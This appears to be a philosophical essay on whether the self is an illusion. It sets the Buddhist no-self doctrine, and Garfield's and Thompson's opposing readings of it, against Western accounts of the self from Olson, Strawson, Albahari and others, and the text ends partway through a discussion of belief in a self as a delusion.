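# Is the Self an Illusion? The Denial of a Soul-Like Self and the Denial of the Self as a Process

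## The no-self doctrine and the two things it might deny

No-self (*anātman* in Sanskrit, *anattā* in Pāli) is the Buddhist teaching that no permanent self exists in or behind a human being. It goes back to the Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE. It is the best-known source of the claim that the self is an illusion. Philosophers who accept the teaching, or most of it, disagree about how much it denies.

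Jay Garfield and Evan Thompson, both philosophers who work on Buddhism and the mind, are a clear case. In *What Does No-Self Really Mean?*, Garfield writes, "We exist as persons, but appear to be selves." For him, a person is the ordinary human being, a changing stream of bodily and mental processes bound up with other people. A self would be something else, and he holds that there are none. In *Précis of Waking, Dreaming, Being*, Thompson (2016) holds that there is a self, which is a process that people keep constructing as they perceive, remember and act. He denies that this makes it an illusion.

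Neither Garfield nor Thompson believes in a soul, although their claims look flatly contradictory. In *Reflections on Reflectivity* (2016), a reply to Thompson, Garfield grants that Thompson, like everyone in the Buddhist tradition, finds no soul that lasts unchanged through a life. In *Sellarsian Buddhism* (2018), Thompson agrees that the self is not a substance and has no independent existence. Both reject a soul-like self, meaning a single, lasting (though not necessarily immortal) thing that is distinct from the body and mental states and that owns and controls them. So they disagree partly over what else the no-self doctrine denies, and some of the disagreement may be about words. Garfield raises the worry that they are stuck in a "verbal quibble" over the English *self*, the Sanskrit *ātman* and the Tibetan *bdag*, but he argues that they are not.

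### Where the doctrine comes from

*Ātman* is the Sanskrit word for "self". In classical Indian philosophy it means the essence of a human being, whatever that turns out to be, as opposed to the whole combination of body, mind and senses. Buddhists called this combination *pudgala*, or "person". Modern philosophers often use "self" and "person" as synonyms, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy*, Indian philosophers almost never did.

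The idea of an ātman developed in the Upaniṣads, the late portions of the Vedas, which are the foundational Hindu scriptures. They describe it mainly as a pure subject of experience, changeless and independent of anyone's mental and physical states. The sage Yājñavalkya calls it "the hearer, though unheard; the thinker, though unthought". Later Hindu schools disagreed about how many selves there are and what they are like. The Nyāya philosophers argued for many separate selves, each a substance that knows and acts. The Advaita Vedānta school held that there is only one self, which is consciousness itself, and that individual people seem separate because of ignorance.

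These thinkers wanted to know what the self is because they thought the answer would free them. According to the Upaniṣads and many of the wandering ascetics of the time, living beings are born again and again, in circumstances that depend on their past deeds. This endless rebirth is bad, and the way to escape it is to overcome ignorance about who one really is. The Buddha started out among those ascetics and kept most of their view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, he disagreed with the others about what this ignorance is. Upaniṣadic teachers held that people suffer because they do not know their true self, while the Buddha taught that they suffer because of the conceit that there is an "I" and a "mine".

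That conceit leads to suffering in roughly the following way. A person who misunderstands what he consists of will, in everyday life, regard some parts of his body and mental life as "I" or "mine". He becomes attached to them, wanting more of what suits them and recoiling from what threatens them. This wanting and recoiling then turn the misunderstanding into a habit. For the Buddha, they also lead to another birth, and so to another round of old age, disease and death. Most of this account makes sense even without rebirth. For example, a man who identifies with his youthful looks will take every new wrinkle as a loss of himself.

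In the early discourse *The Five (Brethren)*, the Buddha teaches the no-self doctrine to five monks in a deer park near Vārāṇasī. He asks them whether the body is constant, then asks the same about each of four kinds of mental factor. The monks answer each time that it is not. He then asks whether it is fitting to regard something inconstant as "This is mine. This is my self. This is what I am." They answer no, and by the end of the discourse all five have let go of clinging and are free.

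In this exchange the Buddha tells the monks only that each factor is not a self. He does not draw the general conclusion that there is no self. *The Not-self Strategy* recounts that on another occasion a man called Vacchagotta asked him whether there is a self, got no reply, and left. The Buddha afterwards explained to his disciple Ānanda that if he had said "there is a self", he would have been siding with those who think persons are eternal. If he had said "there is no self", he would have been siding with those who think persons are annihilated, and would have left Vacchagotta more bewildered than before.

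Some modern readers conclude that the no-self doctrine was practical advice about what to stop identifying with, not a theory of what exists. Others, including Miri Albahari, think the Buddha left room for a self beyond anything we can observe. The wording of the discourses gives these readings some support. But classical Indian philosophers, both Buddhist and Hindu, took him to have denied the self outright, and they were much closer to him than we are. His followers wrote the discourses down only centuries after his death, so we may be unable to know what he himself believed. We can be much more confident that the Buddhist philosophers who came after him denied the ātman and gave arguments against its existence.

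### What a person consists of

The five kinds of factor in the Buddha's questions are the *skandhas*, or aggregates: body, feeling, perception, dispositions and consciousness. Buddhists hold that everything in a human being falls under one of them. Their definitions can seem arbitrary without an example. Maria is standing on a railway platform when someone behind her calls her name.

Body is the physical side of the event, including the ears that pick up the sound and the neck that is about to turn. Feeling here means only the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral quality of the contact between a sense and its object, in this case perhaps a slight unpleasant jolt because the shout is loud. Perception picks out what is distinctive about the object. In *Chewed Up*, a discourse in which the Buddha explains the name of each aggregate, he gives the examples of perceiving blue and yellow. On the platform,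 she perceives the noise as her name in her brother's voice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind in Indian Buddhist Philosophy* (2009) explains that memory and expectation contribute to perception. This is why a stranger beside her hears the same shout and takes no notice.

Dispositions, also translated as "volitions" or "fabrications", are the habits and impulses that push Maria toward a response and affect what she experiences next. She has answered to her name all her life, so she starts to turn before she has thought about it. If she owes her brother money, she may also feel an urge to pretend she has not heard. Consciousness, last on the list, is the bare awareness of the sound. Unlike perception, it registers the sound without yet taking it *as* a name or a voice, though Buddhists also say it holds the rest of the experience together.

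The Buddhist list has no sixth item for Maria herself, whom we ordinarily think of as owning the ears, having the feeling and doing the hearing. The four mental aggregates arise when a sense meets its object and last no longer than that meeting, so the hearing ends when the shout does and something else takes its place. On this account, her thought "that's me" is one more event in the series, and clinging starts with it because it represents the other events as belonging to an owner.

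Most Buddhist philosophers allow that persons exist conventionally, that is, relative to how people group and name things, so it is still correct to say "Maria heard her name". They disagree about how real this makes persons, and modern summaries reflect the uncertainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha (c. 500s B.C.E.)* describes the doctrine as compatible with a conventional self composed of the five aggregates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Buddhist theory of mind treats "self" and "ego" as conventional terms that apply to nothing real. Both accept the five aggregates and leave out any owner of them, but they differ on whether the aggregates together should be called a "self".

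### The two denials

No-self can accordingly mean either of two things.

- Nothing is a soul-like self.
- Not even the process that makes up a person is a self.

The second denial depends on the difference between a thing and a process, which a dancer and a dance illustrate. The dancer exists before and after the dance, but the dance exists only while the dancing goes on. The dance is still real, with a duration and a rhythm. Failing to find it in the dancer's limbs would not show that it is an illusion, because a dance is a process rather than a thing. Thompson uses this comparison for his own view that the "I" is no different from the process that enacts it, as the dance is no different from the dancing. A soul-like self would be more like the dancer, who has the experiences and could in principle exist without them.

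The comparison shows that the first denial leaves the second one open. After failing to find an owner of Maria's hearing, we can still ask whether the hearing, remembering and answering together amount to a self. But the comparison does not settle by itself whether either denial is true. A believer in souls will reply that dancing always requires a dancer, and Thompson can answer that the dancer is the living body, which is not a soul. Thompson accepts the first denial and rejects the second. Garfield accepts both, and does so again in *How to Lose Yourself* (Garfield, Heim and Sharf, 2025), a book of translated Buddhist texts. A Nyāya philosopher would reject the first.

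The two denials are easy to confuse because the self that Buddhists reject is supposed to fill several roles. Writing for IAI, Garfield describes it as the thing that stays the same throughout a lifetime, the subject of experience, the agent of actions, the possessor of body and mind, and what the word "I" ultimately refers to. Only something soul-like could possess both body and mind while being distinct from them. But a process might well be a subject and an agent, and Thompson thinks that is enough to be a self.

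One can deny that the self is a process simply by reserving the word "self" for souls. No process is then a self by definition, but we learn nothing about processes. Thompson suspects Garfield of something like this. Reviewing Garfield's *Losing Ourselves* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he notes that Garfield restricts the word to the ātman, psyche or soul, and then criticizes philosophers who never meant that by it. A reviewer in Lion's Roar's *The Problem with Calling Buddhism a Science* makes nearly the reverse complaint about Thompson. The reviewer says most Buddhists came to believe in a self that is an ongoing process of construction, so Thompson is arguing for their position. If that reviewer is right, the no-self doctrine denies only a soul-like self, and the dispute mostly disappears.

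Some disagreement remains, because Garfield has a case against the process self that doesn't rest on a definition. He argues that experience is too fragmented and many-layered to belong to one unified subject. He makes a similar argument about agency, since actions come from many sources and people often make up their reasons afterwards. He adds that a person's identity as a teacher, a son or a friend comes from dealings with others rather than from one mind. This last point does little to separate him from Thompson, who also includes social life in his account of the self. They do disagree about unity, and whether the process that makes up a person is unified enough to count as a subject and agent doesn't depend on how we define "self".

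Buddhist philosophers recognized that one can refute the wrong thing. In Garfield's retelling, the seventh-century Indian philosopher Candrakīrti imagined a man who fears that a poisonous snake is living in the wall of his house. The man searches the house for an elephant, finds none, and relaxes. Some eight centuries later, the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa warned against denying too little, which leaves the troublesome belief in place, and against denying too much, which leads to the view that we do not exist. If the harmful belief is in a unified subject, disproving souls leaves it untouched, just as the man's search left the snake in the wall. If the harmful belief is in a separate owner, denying the self as a process goes further than the problem requires.

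### The three parts of the claim

"The self is an illusion" is a stronger claim than "there is no self". There are no unicorns, but nobody is under the illusion of seeing one, because nothing in ordinary life looks like a unicorn. Garfield takes over the traditional Indian definition, on which an illusion is something that exists in one way and appears to exist in another. A mirage looks like water, and what is really there is a pattern of refraction in the air. Applied to the self, the definition yields three separate claims:

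1. We seem to ourselves to be a certain kind of thing.
2. Nothing is of that kind.
3. There is something real that we mistake for it.

Each of these claims could be false while the other two are true. If the first is false, people do not seem to themselves to be soul-like owners of their bodies and minds. The Buddhist arguments may then still refute a doctrine that some philosophers and priests have held, but they do not expose an illusion that everyone shares. If the second is false, some people's sense of having a soul is accurate. If the third is false, the appearance is more like a hallucination than a mirage, because nothing real lies behind it. Garfield proposes that something real does lie behind it, namely the person.

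The three claims also mean different things under each denial. The first denies a separate owner, while the second, at least as Garfield argues for it, denies a unified subject and agent. Thompson answers the second directly: if we seem to ourselves to be subjects and agents, and the process that makes us up really is a subject and agent, then the appearance is correct. This holds even though the process is a construction, just as a house is a construction and the people who live in it are not under an illusion.

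## What the word "self" can mean

Thompson is willing to call a process a self if it is a subject and an agent, but Garfield is not. The philosopher Eric Olson thinks such arguments are not about a single topic. In *There is No Problem of the Self* (1998), he argues that the noun "self" has no agreed meaning and that philosophers should stop using it.

Many useful words lack an agreed definition, but Olson argues that philosophers also disagree about what selves are like and what would count as one. He contrasts "self" with "mind". Philosophers cannot agree on what makes something mental, but they agree about much of what mental life is like. For example, they all accept that standing in the rain usually causes people to believe that it is raining. They also agree that beliefs and dreams are mental, if there are any, and that earthquakes are not. Someone who denies that there are minds can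 therefore explain what he is denying. Selves, however, are material or immaterial, permanent or fleeting, identical with people or hidden inside them, depending on the author. "There is no self" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker explains what he means by "self".

Olson does not object to the words "myself" and "self-control". He understands what it means for Fred to lack self-control, but not what it would mean for Fred to have two selves or to swap selves with his twin.

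### Olson's eight accounts

Olson goes through eight answers to the question of what a self is. One comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who looked within himself for a simple, unchanging substance to which his ideas and impressions belonged and did not find it. Olson says most philosophers today see no reason to believe in such a substance. If that is what a self is, there are no selves, and the topic is of little more than historical interest.

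Another answer is that a self is the inner subject of someone's conscious experiences. On this definition, Olson is his own self, because his experiences would not be his if he were not their subject. So if there are no selves, he does not exist, which people who deny the self rarely want to claim.

Olson would be happiest if "self" just meant "person". We know roughly what people are like and how to count them, apart from a few hard cases such as fetuses. But many philosophers reject this use. Some say dogs and dolphins have selves without being people. Others say a person is a public, social being, while a self is private and perhaps beyond description. He finds this last view completely unhelpful, because calling a thing inner and indescribable does not explain what it is.

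On another account, a person's self is whatever they value most, so that losing it would be like being destroyed. Chopin, for example, called the piano his second self. Olson points out that a person's self might then be their brother, and that several people could share one self.

The other three candidates are an unconscious mechanism that unifies consciousness, a psychological attribute such as someone's self-image, and the sum of a person's experiences. The mechanism might be a part of the brain, which physiologists could study like any other organ. A self-image cannot drink coffee or sleep badly, so anyone who thinks that *we* are selves will reject the second account. Olson raises a similar question about the third by asking whether a bundle of thoughts can ride a bicycle.

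One could reply that these are different kinds of self, each with its own problems. Olson thinks this makes "the problem of the self" a pun, as if "the problem of property" covered both the law of ownership and the metaphysics of properties like redness. I think he is right, but the pun is less of a problem than his title suggests. A Buddhist who explains what he means by an ātman and then denies that there is one has made a clear claim. Olson's argument is a good objection to people who don't explain the word, or who change its meaning halfway through.

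Olson's main example is Galen Strawson, a British philosopher who proposed that a human being has many mental selves, one after another, like pearls on a string. Each lasts only as long as an unbroken stretch of attention, typically two or three seconds. Olson asks how these selves are related to Strawson. If Strawson is identical with one of these selves, then he existed for about three seconds, and many different selves wrote his article. Olson doubts that Strawson would have reached this conclusion if he had asked "What sort of thing am I?" without using the word "self".

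### Strawson's and Albahari's lists

Strawson did have a reason for using the word. He wanted to describe how people ordinarily experience themselves, and only then ask whether anything fits the description. In a 1996 essay for the London Review of Books, he says that people think of the self as:

- **a thing**, meaning something that can act and be acted on, rather than a state, an event or a mere process;
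- **mental**, in that its mental side alone is enough to make it a thing, whatever physical side it may also have;
- **single**, as one marble is single and a pile of marbles is not;
- **the bearer of a personality**;
- **distinct** from its thoughts and experiences, and also from its beliefs, memories and character traits;
- **a subject of experience**, which feels and thinks.

Strawson is inclined to add that people think of the self as an agent. None of this requires an immaterial soul. He is a materialist, and he says that materialists have this sense of self as strongly as anyone.

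He also thinks some items on the list are optional. People who are exhausted or lying in a hot bath sometimes feel like a bare point of view with no particular personality, but they still have a sense of being someone. His later book *Selves* cuts the list further. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats persistence over time, agency, personality and distinctness from the whole human being as inessential. That leaves a subject of experience that is a single mental thing. *The I in Me*, in the London Review of Books, describes him as arguing that such selves exist and are not human beings. The rival view is that "I" refers to the human being who says it.

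In *Analytical Buddhism*, Miri Albahari (2006) gives a much longer list of conditions for the self that, on her reading, early Buddhists deny. The example of Maria on the railway platform, hearing her brother call, makes these conditions easier to follow.

Maria's self would be the *subject* to which the shout appears, and it would *seek happiness* and avoid suffering. It would be *unified*, so that the same self hears the shout and sees the train. It would be a *controlling agent*, which decides whether to turn around. It would be present *without break or variation* from moment to moment, and it would last through the years. It would be *bounded*, with a line between what is Maria and what is not. It would also be *unconstructed*, producing her thoughts without being produced by them.

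It would also be a *personal owner*. In *Nirvana and Ownerless Consciousness*, Albahari (2011) separates three kinds of ownership. Maria possesses her coat because she bought it. She owns her headache in a different sense, because it appears to her point of view in a way it appears to nobody else's. Personal ownership is the further feeling that something is *mine* and part of who I am. Albahari's example is a Michael Jackson fan who legally owns a signed record, but also feels that it is his because being a fan is part of his identity. Albahari thinks people feel this way about nearly all their thoughts and sensations, so constantly that they do not notice it.

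Denying a self of this kind means denying that anything meets *all* the conditions at once, so failing one condition is enough to rule a candidate out. Albahari, for example, thinks that awareness is real, unified and unbroken, but she rejects the bounded owner and agent. A longer list of conditions therefore makes it easier to show that there is no such self, but the result tells us less about any particular condition.

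### Which conditions a process could meet

A process can be more thing-like than Strawson's first condition suggests. A storm is a process, yet it damages buildings and loses strength over land. It lasts for days while the air in it keeps changing, and we can count storms and map their rough boundaries. So a process could act and be acted on, endure, and be single and bounded to some degree. It is harder to say whether a process could also be a subject of experience and an agent, since a storm is neither. Thompson thinks the process that makes up a living person is both.

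It is even harder for a process to own experiences if an owner must be separate from what it owns, because the experiences are parts of the process. But in *The Self restated*, Ganeri (2016) argues that a thought is fully one's own when one both lives through it and endorses it, which requires no separate owner. If Maria notices a flash of resentment toward her brother and refuses to act on it, she has the feeling but disowns it in Ganeri's sense. On his view, the self is embodied and emerges from unconscious mechanisms of attention and monitoring. He interprets the early Buddhists as rejecting only a self detached from experiencing and acting.

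A process self consists of mental and bodily activity, so it cannot be unconstructed or distinct from all such activity. It also cannot be strictly invariable, although a pattern in it may stay constant. Albahari holds that being unconstructed underlies all the other features of the self we take ourselves to be. By her definition, then, no process is a self, however unified it is.

Some philosophers give accounts of the self that include no owner. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* defends the view that a self is just a living animal, or possibly an artifact, that represents itself in a certain way. Daniel Dennett treats the self as an abstraction that people use to make sense of one another's behavior, by supposing that all of a person's behavior has a single central source. In *Artifactual selves*, he compares the self to the Equator and to a center of gravity, and denies that being such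 an abstraction makes it an illusion.

Recall that an illusion requires an appearance as well as an absence. This is why the claim that the self is an illusion fares so differently from one meaning to the next:

| What "self" means | Does it exist? | Who holds what | "The self is an illusion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soul-like owner of body and mind | Disputed, but few philosophers today think so | Nyāya philosophers affirm it; Garfield and Thompson deny it | Disputed. Its absence is trivial for anyone who already rejects souls, but it is an illusion only if people seem to themselves to be one |
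| Bounded, unconstructed owner and agent | Disputed | Albahari denies it | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Private being beyond description | Nobody could tell | Olson rejects the account as unhelpful | No clear claim |
| The person, or the animal that represents itself | Yes | Garfield accepts persons but does not call them selves | False |
| What someone values most, or her self-image | Usually | Olson grants that people value things and picture themselves | False, though the picture may be inaccurate |
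| Brain mechanism that unifies consciousness | A question for brain science | Olson lists it without endorsing it | False, since people do not seem to themselves to be brain mechanisms |
| Sum of a person's experiences | Yes, if people have experiences | Olson doubts that it could do what people do | False of the sum; disputed if the sum must also be a subject |
| Short-lived mental subject | Disputed | Strawson affirms it | Disputed |
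| Useful abstraction | Yes, as an abstraction | Dennett affirms it | False |
| Process that is a subject and an agent | Disputed | Thompson and Ganeri affirm it; Garfield denies it | Disputed |

### Two hard cases: amnesia and dreamless sleep

Suppose an injury destroys Maria's memory. She cannot recall her brother or anything else from before this morning, and she will forget today's conversations within minutes. She can still feel a headache and walk to the window to see what made a noise. Has she lost her self?

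If Maria's self is the person, she has not lost it, because she is the patient in the bed. If it is her self-image, she has lost most of it. A believer in a soul-like self can say that this self is intact and has only lost access to its past. On Albahari's account too, Maria may still feel like a bounded owner of her experiences, since Albahari does not count having an autobiography as essential.

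Strawson requires even less. He says a sense of self can be vivid and complete even if it concerns only the present stretch of consciousness, and he offers himself as an example. Writing in January, he was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March. He felt the anxiety as his own, but had no sense that the self he was then aware of would be the one giving the lecture. His memory of his own past is poor, but he is not an amnesiac, and he can make plans. If his report is accurate, not everyone has a strong sense of lasting through time.

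On Thompson's view, Maria has lost part of her self. In passages that Garfield quotes, Thompson says that memory and anticipation allow people to think of themselves as an "I" with a story line through time, and Maria has lost much of this. But he also says that, on the minimal notion, a self is a subject and agent who can tell her own experiences and actions from other people's, and Maria can still tell that her headache is hers. A partial loss makes sense if the self is a process with several strands, but not if it is a simple substance, which has no parts to lose.

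Dreamless sleep raises a different problem, because experience seems to stop. Most neuroscientists and philosophers of mind regard it as a blackout. The person obviously survives the night, and a soul-like self could too, though it would have nothing to observe. Strawson's short-lived selves do not survive the night, just as they do not survive a lapse of attention during the day.

A process theorist has to choose which process the self is. If it is a process of *experience*, it stops when Maria falls into dreamless sleep and starts again later. It can still be the same self, just as a cricket match that stops overnight is the same match in the morning, but something has to make it the same, such as memory or the continuing life of the body. If the self is instead the whole activity of a living body, it continues while she sleeps. Thompson writes that the self "comes and goes depending on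 how we are aware", which suggests the first choice. Elsewhere, however, Thompson counts the body as well as the experience of being someone, and the body stays active during dreamless sleep.

The blackout view may also be wrong. The Yoga and Vedānta schools, along with Indian and Tibetan Buddhists, hold that a subtle awareness continues in dreamless sleep, and Thompson argues that the evidence from sleep science does not rule this out. Even if they are right, it is unclear whether that awareness would be a self. In *Steps Toward a Neurophenomenology of Conscious Sleep*, Thompson (2015) notes that followers of Advaita Vedānta would object to calling the state "selfless", because they hold that the true self is consciousness and is *more* apparent in that state than in waking life. Someone who means a bounded agent by "self" could say that the same state involves no self.

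Neither case alone shows that a self is unreal. For example, Albahari points out that if the feeling of ownership disappears in deep sleep, that does not prove there was never an owner.

### When the dispute is merely verbal

The writer Will Wilkinson suspects that people who deny the self often reach that conclusion because of how they define it. He was responding to the psychologist Bruce Hood, whom Sam Harris interviewed in *The Illusion of the Self* (2012). Hood said that most of us experience ourselves as autonomous individuals with a coherent identity. He called this experience an illusion because it does not exist independently of the person having it and is not what it seems. His first reason is far too weak. No headache exists independently of the person who has it, so by that standard headaches are illusions too, and the claim that the self is an illusion becomes trivially true.

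Wilkinson, quoted on the blog Jaltcoh (2012), replies that such sceptics commit a "fallacy of disappointed expectations". They start from an extravagant idea of what a self must be, find nothing that fits it, and conclude that there is no self. He finds the same pattern in scepticism about morality, consciousness and free will.

This is only sometimes a mistake. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable", but when physicists split the atom, they concluded that atoms have parts, not that there are no atoms. When people stopped believing in magic, though, they concluded that there are no witches. Magic was more central to the idea of a witch than indivisibility was to the idea of an atom. Wilkinson is right about the self if the idea of a self can do without a separate, unconstructed owner, as the idea of an atom could do without indivisibility.

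Buddhists have a reason to think it is more like magic. They want to identify the belief that makes people cling and suffer, and they say it is the belief in an owner. If people do take themselves to be such owners, it is not extravagant to include ownership in the definition. Otherwise Wilkinson's charge is right, so his objection depends on a psychological question that a definition can't settle.

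The same question comes up between Garfield and Thompson. Garfield can reserve "self" for the ātman, psyche or soul, but even this usage has some difficulties. Greder (2023) remarks that equating the Indian ātman with the Christian psyche is contested, and Thompson notes that most Hindu schools deny that the ātman acts, whereas Garfield's self is an agent.

In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Thompson mainly objects that Garfield does not keep to this meaning when he discusses philosophers who see the self as a feature of experience itself. Garfield also says that philosophers who think of the self as a narrative are really talking about persons. Thompson replies that several of them, including Charles Taylor and Paul Ricoeur, had reasons for using both "person" and "self". For them, a person is a concrete individual with a name, a time and a culture, while "self" typically refers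 to that individual's subjectivity as it inquires into itself.

Garfield's defense is that everyone has an innate tendency to believe in a soul-like self, and that philosophical arguments for a self only elaborate this illusion. That might be true of some philosophers, but he would have to show it for each view, and his definition doesn't show it. He also relies too heavily on the definition in an excerpt from *Losing Ourselves* (Garfield, 2022), where he argues that even if neuroscientists found a center of our identity, it would not be a self because many processes would make it up. This follows only if a self cannot consist of many processes, which Thompson denies.

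Olson's remedy of stating the disagreement without the word "self" works well here, and sometimes very little disagreement remains. The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) compares Hood with the philosopher Julian Baggini. Both use "illusion" for something that is not as it seems, but Baggini insists that the self is real because there is a coherent individual with fairly stable characteristics. Hood need not deny that there is such an individual, so the two differ mostly over what to call that individual. The choice of words can still matter in practice, since readers who hear that the self is an illusion may take this to mean that they do not exist.

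With Garfield and Thompson, more is left. Their dispute over whether a human being is one unified subject and agent can be stated without the word "self", and so can two others:

- Does everyone have a deep-seated belief that he is a separate owner of his body and mind? Garfield says yes, and Thompson says that Garfield has not shown it.
- Does the unity of a human being depend on how people talk and classify things? Garfield says yes. Thompson says that it does not entirely, because a living body maintains itself as one individual whatever anyone calls it.

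They would still disagree about all three if Garfield agreed tomorrow to call persons "selves".

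## What kind of error the illusion would be

Garfield says that everyone has an innate tendency to believe in a soul-like self, and he also compares the self to an optical illusion. But people can see an optical illusion without believing that things are as they look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line whose ends branch outward. It still looks shorter to people who have measured both lines and know that they are equal. The error about the self could therefore lie in how things seem to people, in what they believe, or in both.

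### Illusion, hallucination, delusion and fiction

An *illusion*, as Garfield defines it, misrepresents something that exists. The refracted light in a mirage is real, and so are the Müller-Lyer lines, which the experience gets wrong only in their length.

A *hallucination* is an experience that seems to present something when nothing there corresponds to it, as when a man alone in a silent house hears a voice. If he had mistaken the sound of the wind for a voice, that would be an illusion instead.

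A *delusion* is a false or baseless belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. It usually involves strong feelings and has bad effects on the person's life. If the man becomes convinced that the voice is God's and that God has chosen him for a great mission, he is deluded. People can hallucinate without being deluded. A woman who has taken LSD may hear the clouds singing hymns and know that the drug is responsible.

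A *fiction* is something people make up and can discuss without thinking it exists. Readers can agree that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without being mistaken. They would be mistaken if they thought he was a real person, for example if they wrote to him there and expected an answer.

### Albahari's formula

In *Analytical Buddhism*, Albahari defines an illusion more exactly. If something, X, appears to a person to exist in a certain manner, F, but does not really exist in that manner, then X-as-F is illusory. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, X is the line with arrowheads and F is being shorter than the other line.

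Let X be the mental and bodily process that makes up Maria, and let F be "single, lasting and unconstructed". When she hears her brother's shout, recognizes his voice and turns around, it may seem to her that one thing did all of this, that the same thing was there yesterday, and that it has her thoughts without being a product of them. If Albahari is right, there are many events, which keep giving way to others, and Maria's impression of being a separate owner is itself a product of her thoughts and desires. The process then does not exist as it appears, so the process-as-F is illusory.

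The process is still there, just as the lines are still there after we measure them. On this reading, anyone who calls the self an illusion presupposes that something real is being misperceived. The claim then cannot show that the process is not a self, only that if it is one, it is a different sort of self from what it seemed.

The result changes if X is the self. Antoine Panaïoti's *Illusion or Delusion?* (2021) explains that, in Albahari's view, the self appears to exist as something unconstructed. If a self is unconstructed by definition and everything in Maria is constructed, then there is no X, and her experience is more like hearing the voice in the silent house. Albahari's formula fits both readings, because she treats hallucinations and delusions as kinds of illusion.

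Philipp Schmidt (2021) reports in *Self-Experience and the Feeling of Being Oneself* that the philosopher Tom McClelland distinguishes an "illusion model", on which the self is a real material thing that seems immaterial, from a "hallucination model", on which there is no self for our experience to misrepresent. Suppose Maria says "I am hungry". On the illusion model, she is talking about something real, even if she has the wrong idea of what it is, just as a child who thinks the sun is a small disc is still talking about the sun. On the hallucination model, if "I" is supposed to refer to a self, it refers to nothing.

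Garfield's view differs from McClelland's illusion model mainly in that he calls the real thing a person and refuses to call it a self.

### Struhl's three forms of the illusion

In *What Kind of an Illusion Is the Illusion of Self*, Karsten Struhl (2020) argues that the illusion takes three forms, which reinforce one another.

One kind of illusion is wish fulfilment. Sigmund Freud called a belief an illusion when a wish is a prominent motive for holding it. Struhl thinks belief in a lasting self serves people's wish to survive death and their wish for their lives to have a larger meaning. But Freud allowed that such beliefs may be true, so belief in a soul could be an illusion in his sense even if the soul is real.

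Another form is what Struhl calls a cognitive illusion, a false belief that people take for granted and find hard to give up. He attributes much of this illusion to language. "I think" has a subject and a verb, which suggests an "I" that exists apart from the thinking. "It is raining" has the same structure, but nobody looks for an "it" that does the raining.

The last form is a felt "I", which Struhl says remains even in people who accept the arguments against a self. When we look in a mirror, for example, we take the reflection to be the outside of an inner "me". He compares this feeling to the Kanizsa square, a drawing of four black discs with a wedge missing from each. Most people see a white square in the middle, though its sides are not drawn. They find no line when they look closely at the gap between two discs, but they see the square again when they look at the whole drawing.

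Struhl suggests that advanced meditators go back and forth in the same way, losing the felt "I" under close attention and regaining it when they have to make plans or deal with other people. He finds some support in the story of Khemaka, a disciple of the Buddha who no longer regards any of the aggregates as his self. Khemaka admits that a sense of "I am" still clings to him, like the smell of lye in a washed cloth.

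Mark Siderits, a philosopher who has written on Buddhist arguments about persons, rejects two of the three forms, at least as Struhl uses them. In *Born Believers?* (2021), Siderits points out that the belief cannot come from wishing. Death threatens my projects only if I already regard them as mine, so the wish to survive presupposes the belief it was meant to explain. The wish could still explain why people resist giving up the belief.

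Siderits also doubts that there is a felt "I" comparable to the Kanizsa square. Suppose he sees a mango and remembers how much he enjoyed his first one. He can describe this without the word "I", by saying that a present sight has triggered the memory of an earlier taste in the series of mental events connected with this brain and body. He thinks this description leaves out nothing about how the experience feels. But we can also describe the Kanizsa drawing completely without mentioning a square, and people still see one. Whether there is a felt "I" depends on what people's experience is like, and we can't learn that from a paraphrase.

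Siderits's own proposal, that the sense of "I" is a bundle of habits of thought and feeling, is more persuasive. If another shopper buys the mango and eats it with delight, Siderits feels jealous, as if his own pleasure mattered more than the other man's, even though he may know that it does not. On this view, someone who loses the sense of "I" sees the same world as before but reacts to it differently. Siderits thinks these habits are probably not inborn, because children seem to attribute mental states to themselves only after learning to attribute them to others. He suspects that cultures that taught a sense of "I" outlasted those that did not.

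In *Is the Self Really That Kind of Illusion?*, Anand Vaidya (2021) uses a narrower definition, on which an illusion always involves a real thing that looks like something else. His model is the Indian example of a man who sees a rope as a snake. A football fan who believes his team will win because he wants it to is being hopeful, not experiencing an illusion. Vaidya therefore discards wish fulfilment and cognitive illusion, and then asks when anyone has *experienced* being permanent. He says that to experience this, he would have to monitor himself all the time. That requirement is too strong, since a mountain looks permanent at a glance. His argument about control is stronger. He thinks that at least limited control is real, because we could hardly have the idea of complete control if we had never had any control. A Buddhist who denies only a complete controller can agree.

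Vaidya also asks who is under the illusion. Someone who discovers that her snake is a rope must be the one who saw the snake, or she could not realize that she had been wrong. Likewise, if Maria discovers that her self was an illusion, she must have existed before and after the discovery. This is a good objection to the view that nobody exists. It does not support a soul, and Vaidya doesn't think it does, because he takes the self to be a temporary phase of a person. Garfield can answer that a person, rather than a self, makes the discovery. But this person must be unified enough to connect what she sees now with what she saw earlier, and a process theorist may reasonably ask why such a person is not a self.

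Struhl (2021), in *The Illusion of Self Revisited*, replied to his critics and amended his position in some ways.

### Is belief in a self a delusion?

Panaïoti argues that Buddhist philosophers were describing a delusion rather than an illusion. Buddhists say that confusion about the self fills people's lives with fear, greed and jealousy, which an illusion like the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't do. Much of his case is a criticism of Albahari, who changed her mind about this.

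In 2006, Albahari regarded the sense of self as an illusion with some features of a delusion. She thought nobody could have it without being fooled by it, and that it did not come through any of the five senses. In this it resembles a paranoid man's sense that aliens are watching him. She did not classify it as a delusion because she thought delusions involve some malfunction, whereas the sense of self is normal. Panaïoti objects that she uses "sense impression" in two ways. When we look at the Müller-Lyer lines, our eyes receive light and we get a false impression. The paranoid man's "sense" of being watched has no such source; it is just an impression on which he bases his belief.

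Panaïoti's own account begins with the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to her, such as her husband. She recognizes her husband's face but lacks the usual emotional response to it. Following the philosopher Philip Gerrans, Panaïoti says that the delusion starts only when the woman explains this strange experience by telling herself that the man is an impostor, and that it takes hold when she fails to dismiss this explanation as far-fetched. For Panaïoti, delusions in general are bad explanations in the form of stories about oneself.

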